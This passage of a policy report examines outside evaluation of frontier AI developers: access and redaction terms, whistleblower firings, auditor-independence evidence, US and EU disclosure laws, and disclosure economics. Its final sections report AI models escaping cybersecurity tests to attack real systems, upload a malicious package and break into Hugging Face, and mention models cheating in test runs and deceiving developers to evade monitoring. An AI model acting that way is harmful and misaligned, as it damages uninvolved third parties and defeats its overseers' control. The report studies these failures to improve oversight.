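| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Some technical staff, with an escort on site |
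| Redaction | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Sensitive information, with no right for evaluators to disclose the redactions independently |
| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | A broad public summary of a 61-page private report |

Readers of the summer pilot's summary can't tell whether the material left out was technical detail or worse findings. For its Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, METR could tell readers about any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Apollo's terms are an improvement because Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

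Apollo is also restricted in publishing what OpenAI staff tell it. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an accurate statement out of the report if no record backs it up.

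In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. These are fair reasons to start with small pilots, but assessors who have to ask for each extra conversation do not have the access an employee has.

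### What employees can tell an auditor

METR learned of the missing answer in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic shared details of its follow-up. Evaluators often depend on insiders because documents rarely list what their writers left out. Insiders decide what to share partly based on what they think will happen to them afterwards.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR for that investigation.

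OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its first statement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, referred to rules on accessing and handling such information. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company later described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not describe what the researchers had done.

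The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies leaking any. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed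 to third-party evaluators.

The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers can't easily answer an accusation that nobody has stated in detail. Both accounts might be partly right, since an employee could share something in good faith as part of the job and still break a written policy.

Whoever is right, other employees who see METR's main contact lose his job, and cannot find out which conversation was the problem, have reason to say less to METR. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell an assessor.

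The November pilots partly achieve that, because employees approved by OpenAI know that talking to Apollo is part of the job. For everyone else, the terms may have the opposite effect. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report that a manager had switched off a safeguard would probably not do so on those terms. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

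### Choosing and paying the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, also treats the timing and depth of an outside assessment as the developer's decision. An evaluator known for asking awkward questions may therefore get less work, even if no developer asks anyone to change a finding.

METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to its *Featured Research* page. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. METR can afford to do so because it has other backers, and its *Updates* page reports funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It still depends on developers' willingness to give it access.

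According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, OpenAI pays other outside testers with money or subsidised computing, and says payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. An evaluator could still wonder whether OpenAI will hire it again after a bad result.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture raises the question of whether a commercial partner can meet that standard. In September, Anthropic announced that it was working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

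Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic for survival. But it earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would make that harder. A test based only on financial dependence would miss this conflict. Faculty's specialists could still do excellent work, and Anthropic describes its partnerships other than METR's as early and more limited in access. But readers would have good reason to want a second opinion on a favourable finding from Accenture.

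### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. The state's regulator required certain polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers conducted with the regulator over two years and which covered 473 plants.

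The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the usual one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more for accurate readings. The researchers used independent measurements to check how accurate the auditors' readings were in both groups.

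Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so having more honest auditors does not fully explain the difference.

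Plants in the new system also cut their emissions, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Truthful reports seem to have reduced emissions because the regulator could impose costly penalties, including closing a plant.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or re-checks. AI audits also differ from pollution audits. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent reviewers might disagree about whether an AI safety argument is convincing. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. The greater danger is probably that they choose a favourable scope or judge more leniently.

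Re-checks look like the easiest part to copy, at least for factual claims such as how often a filter failed, how many employees answered a survey or whether a log was on. Suppose a second team checks one claim in five, chosen at random after the first report is complete, and always recognises a false claim. An auditor who let one false claim through would have a 20% chance of being caught, and an auditor who let five through would have about a 67% chance. The second team would need the same access as the first, which at present only the developer can grant.

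Central payment would also transfer fairly well to AI. Developers could pay into a fund that someone else controls, so an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on pleasing a particular company. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and an evaluator who has spent months learning one company's systems is more useful there than a newcomer. A fund could instead choose at random among the few qualified teams every year or two, or let one team stay and randomly choose only who re-checks its work. But Gujarat's auditors had a legal right to be in the plant, and they reported to a body that could punish the plant. Choosing auditors more fairly would do less for AI if the developer could still narrow the audit's scope or decline to act on the findings.

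### Why developers want limits

Developers do have real secrets to protect. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and even a careful researcher can't forget one company's methods while working at the other.

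Leaks could also harm the public. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can study a company's safety filters may learn how to get past them, and that attackers would want the same information. Even grey-box access has risks, since the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details such as its size. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also lists security among the main risks of outside access in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*. Its list includes the risk that researchers could face legal claims for breaking a contract or getting round a company's controls.

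Outside testers have had security problems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two external testing partners. The same month, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach anything sensitive.

These are better reasons for controlling what evaluators take away than for restricting what they can look at. During the summer pilot at OpenAI, the two researchers used company devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues list similar protections from other industries, including temporary accounts, records of every file opened and rooms for reading documents on site. Such controls are easier to apply in an embedded evaluation than when a model is sent to an outside laboratory. "Least privilege",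 another measure on their list, is harder to reconcile with an audit because it gives people only the information their role requires, and auditors often can't know which information they need until they have seen it.

Some information is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, but architecture affects whether a model has to work through a problem in readable text or can do most of the work in numbers that no person can follow. A company would find the second kind of model much harder to monitor. Anthropic could tell METR which kind its models are without revealing the whole design, but METR would have to trust the answer unless it could check it another way.

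The public must similarly trust a company that redacts a report. METR can tell readers that it disagrees with one of Anthropic's redactions, but readers cannot assess the dispute without seeing the missing text. A third person trusted by both sides could read the text privately and say whether the redaction was justified, much as a judge can inspect a confidential document without making it public. The company would have to show the secret to one more person, but it would no longer be the only one assessing what needs to be removed.

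## What disclosure laws require developers to report

Developers can negotiate with auditors over access, but they must meet legal reporting duties. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and companies can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the Act.

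The three state laws share much of their wording. All address "catastrophic risk", meaning mass casualties or very large damage from a model that helps with weapons, escapes control, or carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight. All apply most of their requirements only to large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three.

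| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, under a binding act | In force | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Report on a released model | Model Report to the AI Office, with later updates | Public summary of risk assessments at release | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
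| Risk from internal use | No separate report | Confidential summary, normally every three months | As in California | As in California |
| Notice of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside check | External evaluators, with exemptions | None | None | Annual audit |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

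A company that doesn't sign the EU code still has to assess its most capable models, reduce the risks they pose and report serious incidents, because the AI Act requires it. It has to show its compliance in some other way. For companies that do sign, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The fines in the table are for breaking the Act.

### What goes into the reports

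The code requires far more detail than the state laws. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the code gives the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. In a separate framework document, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

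The Model Report must also contain raw evidence, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model cheats in 12.6% of its runs, the rate AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, five random samples have about a 51% chance of including no cheating.

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. The law doesn't mention a safety margin, so a developer could arguably give the result only as "the risk is low". A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and nothing about risk. The RAISE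 Act and SB 315 have almost identical provisions.

Large developers must also publish their framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's thresholds, safeguards, use of third parties and response to incidents. New York's law requires developers to describe these "in detail", a phrase missing from the other two laws. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer can still move a threshold as its models get close to it, but readers will have a dated explanation to examine.

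The state laws go further than the code for models that never leave the company. A signatory to the code writes a Model Report when it is about to put a model on the market, so a system like Anthropic's Model 2 might never have one, though the code expects lighter tests throughout a model's life. The state laws require large developers to regularly send officials a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Model 2 could therefore appear in a summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public could not read it because all three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

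New York and Illinois also have disclosure statements, which have little to do with safety. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The Illinois statement covers the company's identity, offices, major owners and contact people.

### Who sees the full text

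The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public may get much less, because Measure 10.2 of the code requires a signatory to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and lets it remove sensitive commercial information. The signatory initially decides whether publication is necessary.

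In the United States, the main safety documents are public from the start, but developers can redact them. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. None of these provisions gives officials routine access to what the developer removed. An attorney general could presumably seek it in an investigation, but would first need reason to suspect that the missing text mattered.

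The recipients also differ. California and Illinois direct reports to their emergency agencies, which mostly prepare for disasters. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and the act provides for rulemaking. That office could eventually set out what a risk assessment should look like, which the other two states leave largely to developers.

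### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Signatories of the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment. One of two exemptions covers a company that cannot find anyone suitable after an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption may matter a lot because few organisations can assess a frontier model.

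The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. A reference model has normally been through the full process, although models already on the market when the code came out can also qualify.

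Exempting a slightly cheaper version of an old model from another month of testing makes sense, but the exemption depends on benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses, and a poor setup could make a new model look no more capable than the last. The code requires the developer to use good methods and a wide margin for error in this comparison, but the exemption removes the evaluators who might notice a mistake.

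Measure 3.5 also gives evaluators rights after a model's release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give enough evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Those rules may not allow the company to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless there are exceptional reasons, such as that publishing the finding would materially increase the risk. This right to publish is stronger than SecureBio's under Anthropic's first tier, where SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission and Anthropic has announced no time limit on that requirement. But the 30-day limit may not help SecureBio, because it is reviewing a report and Measure 3.5 is about testing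 models.

### The Illinois audits

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) points out that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the act. That section covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. Incident reporting is in a different section, so a company could pass the audit even if it had failed to report an incident.

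The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied. It must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend any applicable improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance. The lead auditor must sign the report, which also lists the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the information they reviewed.

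Large developers must follow their own frameworks, so the auditor has to check what staff actually do. Such a check could catch a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor filters, but OpenAI's November pilots don't include one. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a lax framework can pass more easily.

The audit rules address some of the conflicts of interest described earlier. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's usual system. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term would cover a commercial partner such as Accenture.

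The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act sets no minimum length for an audit and does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. It requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which do not yet exist for frontier AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary expertise.

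Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too, so the auditor may see evidence that the state does not. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to dispute a redaction in public.

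An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. In September 2026 the state followed with SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but leave audits voluntary. Executive Order N-9-26 brings some dates forward. Rules for auditors could make voluntary audits more trustworthy, and might help Illinois if the same firms work in both states.

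### When an incident becomes reportable

The incident rules have short deadlines, but they cover fewer events than a reader might expect. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
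- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's filters. Theft alone is not reportable under the state definition, but the code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The signatory must then provide updates on unresolved cases at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving them.

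A cyberattack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious breach under the code. The state laws would require developers to report it only if it met their high threshold for catastrophic harm, injured someone, or involved certain kinds of deception against OpenAI itself.

Late amendments narrowed California's definition of a reportable incident. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, they limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. This spares officials from handling many minor reports, and companies can still report more voluntarily. But near misses are often the best warning that safety margins are shrinking, and only the deception category clearly covers them.

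The states also differ in when the reporting period begins. In California, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident. The RAISE amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief, so a company there can't postpone its deadline by keeping an internal investigation open after the facts have become fairly clear. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

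### False and misleading statements

All three state laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The laws also prohibit large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule covers statements outside official reports, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

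The exemption would matter in a case like Anthropic's February list of safeguards, which included filters that were not running for contractors. That looks like an honest mistake, but a court would also have to decide the harder question of whether it was reasonable not to check.

Only the state attorneys general can bring cases for penalties. MultiState notes that none of the laws creates a private right of action, although SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation. The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, while an earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By comparison, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion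 could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. The AI Act allows fines for breaking its rules on these models and for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it requests information.

In California and Illinois, the ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses set fines only for large developers.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the rule gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection is partly right. A large developer can't stay completely silent, because it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, but it can use a vague word such as "low", which an attorney general would find much harder to prove false than a stated margin of 20 points. The code's requirement to give details of the margin counters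 this vagueness, though it mainly benefits the AI Office.

Officials also have to find out that a statement is false, and employees are often the first to know. SB 53 and the Illinois act protect staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and under the Illinois act also to the state's emergency agency. Neither law lists outside evaluators, so an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to METR could not rely on these provisions.

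### Bills, pledges and federal pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act is a bill, and developers would have to follow it only if it became law. The White House accord's pledge on independent assessment is not enforceable in court, so a signatory that quietly dropped its assessor would break a promise but face no legal liability under the accord. If it kept telling the public that the assessor was still at work, however, it might well violate the state rules on misleading statements.

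Federal law could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to pre-empt state AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom's office attacked it the same day in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). Tech Jacks Solutions reports that in March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress give the federal government authority to pre-empt state AI rules. Illinois enacted its law less than four months later. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, so an act of Congress could remove some or all of its duties without California repealing anything.

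California and Illinois also allow some federal rules to substitute for their own. California officials can designate a federal rule with incident reporting at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent independent audits.

### If a margin halves after release

Suppose a developer signs the EU code and sells its model in Europe and all three states. It releases the model in early 2027 with a 20-point margin below its threshold for biological weapons. Two months later, outside researchers find a better way to prompt the model, and the company's staff confirm that the true margin is 10 points. Nobody has been hurt, and the company still thinks the risk is acceptable.

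Under Measure 7.6 of the code, the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has become materially weaker. One example in the code is a development suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. An error that removes half the margin seems to fit this example. The company could reply that the remaining 10 points are still enough to support the justification. That would be hard to argue if its original report had said that a margin below 15 points would undo the justification, so the strength of the reply depends largely on how specific the company was before release.

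The deadline is loose because the company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once the company's own management approves it, so the five days start then. If staff spend six weeks retesting the model and managers take another week to approve the update, the AI Office could see it eight weeks after the discovery. In some circumstances the code allows a further short delay.

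A signatory must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) are unchanged. In this case, only the company's knowledge of the model has changed, so the company might claim the exception. It would still have a separate duty to correct a justification that no longer holds.

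However, if the company caused the drop itself, for example by connecting the model to new laboratory software, it would have to reassess the risk and complete the update before releasing the change. It would also have to act early if it could foresee the remaining 10 points running out.

In California, the company probably doesn't have to tell anyone. The better prompting method is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The model is also unchanged, so the company has no new release that would require a transparency report. If staff use the model internally and the company reassesses the risk from that use, the finding should appear in its next confidential summary, which could be up to three months away. A summary about internal use might leave out the danger from customers' use.

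If the company had promised in its framework to publish any large fall in a margin, SB 53 would require it to do so. It would also be unwise for the company to repeat the 20-point figure, which was an honest estimate at release but would now be a knowingly false statement. The law does not specify whether leaving the old report online counts as repeating it.

The RAISE Act leads to the same result, since its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents. So does the Illinois act until 2028. After that, an auditor might find the reassessment while checking whether the company followed its framework, but an annual audit could be many months away. Even then, the auditor would have to report the smaller margin only if it revealed a compliance problem. The White House accord would not give anyone an enforceable right to be told about the reassessment.

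A state could close this gap by requiring developers to state a margin and to give notice within, say, 15 days of learning that they have lost half of it. Such a rule would discourage companies from looking hard for better ways to prompt their own models, so it would work best alongside evaluators who can look without the company's permission. If the researchers in this example had been external evaluators under Measure 3.5, the company could normally have withheld their findings for no more than 30 business days. The public might then have learned of the smaller margin after six weeks, two weeks before the AI Office received the company's update.

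## When suspending tests or reports can hide declining safety

The developer in the last example lost half its safety margin and could stay publicly silent for weeks without breaking a rule. Economists have studied what people should infer from such silence, mostly in cases where companies have information relevant to investors. Applying their models to AI developers is only illustrative, because safety margins are much harder to measure than profits.

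### Why silence is usually bad news

Suppose five developers have safety margins of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points. Outsiders know these five figures but not which developer has which, and they know that every developer has measured its own margin. If nobody publishes, outsiders will assume that each margin is the average, 50. The developers with 70 and 90 publish to show that they are above it. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. That leaves 10 and 30, with an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Even if the last developer stays silent, outsiders can infer that its margin is 10.

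Economists call this process unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the theory and explains that unravelling is complete if disclosure is free and outsiders know that the sender is informed. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the sender must also be able to prove any true claim.

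*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that disclosure costs stop the unravelling only when they are so high that some companies would rather let outsiders assume the worst about them than prove otherwise. A developer might make that choice to avoid publishing exactly how its model could help build a weapon, but it is less likely to do so to avoid publishing a score. The need to protect the details is therefore a poor reason for withholding the result.

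### When silence could be innocent

In 1985, Dye studied what happens when outsiders don't know whether the sender has any information. Suppose safety margins are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer has a test result with probability p, and otherwise knows no more than outsiders. It can publish or withhold a result, but it cannot prove that it has none. It will withhold any result below a cut-off of 100s, where s is a fraction between 0 and 1.

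A silent developer may simply have no result. The probability of this is 1 − p, and the margin is then 50 on average. Or the developer may be hiding a result below the cut-off. The probability of this is ps, and the margin is then 50s on average. Outsiders can't tell the difference, so they use the weighted average:

estimate = [50(1 − p) + 50s × ps] ÷ [(1 − p) + ps]

A developer whose result is exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or hiding it, so the estimate must equal 100s. Substituting 100s and rearranging gives

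ps²/2 + (1 − p)s − (1 − p)/2 = 0

and the solution is s = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a developer holds a result | Cut-off, which is also the estimate for a silent developer | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 49 | 95% | 5% |

A general suspension of testing lowers p, the probability that a developer has a test result. When p is 0.9, a developer with a safety margin of 30 publishes its result, because outsiders would assume a margin of 24 if it didn't. If a suspension lowers p to 0.5, the same developer withholds its result, because outsiders will then assume 41. A developer with a margin of 10 withholds its result in both cases, but the suspension increases outsiders' overestimate of its margin from 14 points to 31.

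The suspension doesn't necessarily increase the number of hidden results, because developers have fewer results to hide. At both values of p, between 20 and 22 in every 100 developers are hiding one. But developers now hide 41% of their results instead of 24%, and outsiders have less reason to suspect any particular developer. The number of hidden results would rise if developers kept testing in private while outsiders believed that half had stopped. If 90% still had results and hid those below 41, about 37 in every 100 would be hiding one.

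Dye's model assumes that published results are true, that publishing is free, and that outsiders know p and reason correctly. It also assumes that whether a developer has a result doesn't depend on what the result is. That is doubtful for AI, because a developer that expects a bad result can put off the test, which would make silence a worse sign than the table suggests. Finally, the model assumes that developers always want to look safe, but they also want to look capable. For example, OpenAI publicised GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, even though a more capable model has a smaller margin below any given threshold.

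Withholding is not inevitable. *Random Disclosure Costs* describes another equilibrium for this kind of uncertainty, in which nobody withholds strategically, so there is more disclosure than in Dye's equilibrium.

### Five conditions for concealment

Margins can also shrink during a suspension without outsiders noticing. Suppose p is 0.5 and better models have reduced the range of margins to 0–60, but outsiders still believe it is 0–100. They will assume a silent developer has a margin of 41, when the true average for silent developers is about 26. If p had stayed at 0.9, the error would have been about 8 points instead of 15.

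A suspension is therefore most likely to conceal a decline in safety when all of these conditions hold:

- safety is falling
- no other channel reveals the fall
- the developer knows more about it than outsiders do
- silence has an innocent explanation
- the developer will not have to supply the missed results later.

Removing one of these conditions can be enough to keep a suspension from hiding a decline in safety. If another body keeps testing the same models for the same danger, people can learn of the decline from its results. If silence has no innocent explanation, people will assume the worst, as in the example with five developers. If the developer must publish the missed results later, it can only delay the bad news.

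If the developer also stops its own tests, it may know no more than outsiders do about a decline in safety. It would not be concealing the decline, but the decline could be more dangerous because nobody could respond to it. The developer could accurately report that it "has no evidence" of a problem, but readers would learn very little from that.

### Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity tests

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. It had started searching its own transcripts that day and found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

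The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the test environment.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, extracting login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

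Anthropic could not reasonably keep running such tests before it knew how to contain them. It gave a specific reason for stopping and published enough detail for outsiders to judge that reason. While the tests were on hold, outsiders also had information from AISI, which reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own testing.

Anthropic resumed its internal tests first, and on 31 August it announced that external tests had resumed too. Reuters reports that the external tests had been paused for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes made during the pause. When a model tries to escape, a new classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell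 the model what it may attack.

The announcement did not list the external tests that Anthropic had missed or commit the company to publishing their results later. That leaves a small gap in the public record. If a model's cyber abilities had improved sharply in August, a reader could not tell from the announcement whether anyone had tested that version.

The larger failure came before the halt, when evidence of the incidents went unread for up to three months. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the hacking if the companies had kept quiet. Their argument fits Anthropic's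 incidents better than OpenAI's, because in OpenAI's case Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity.

These tests were designed to measure how well Claude could hack, but they also revealed its willingness to harm real systems to complete a task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it can't succeed within the rules. A long halt to cybersecurity tests could therefore hide a decline in alignment as well as a rise in hacking ability.

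### Stopping development along with the tests

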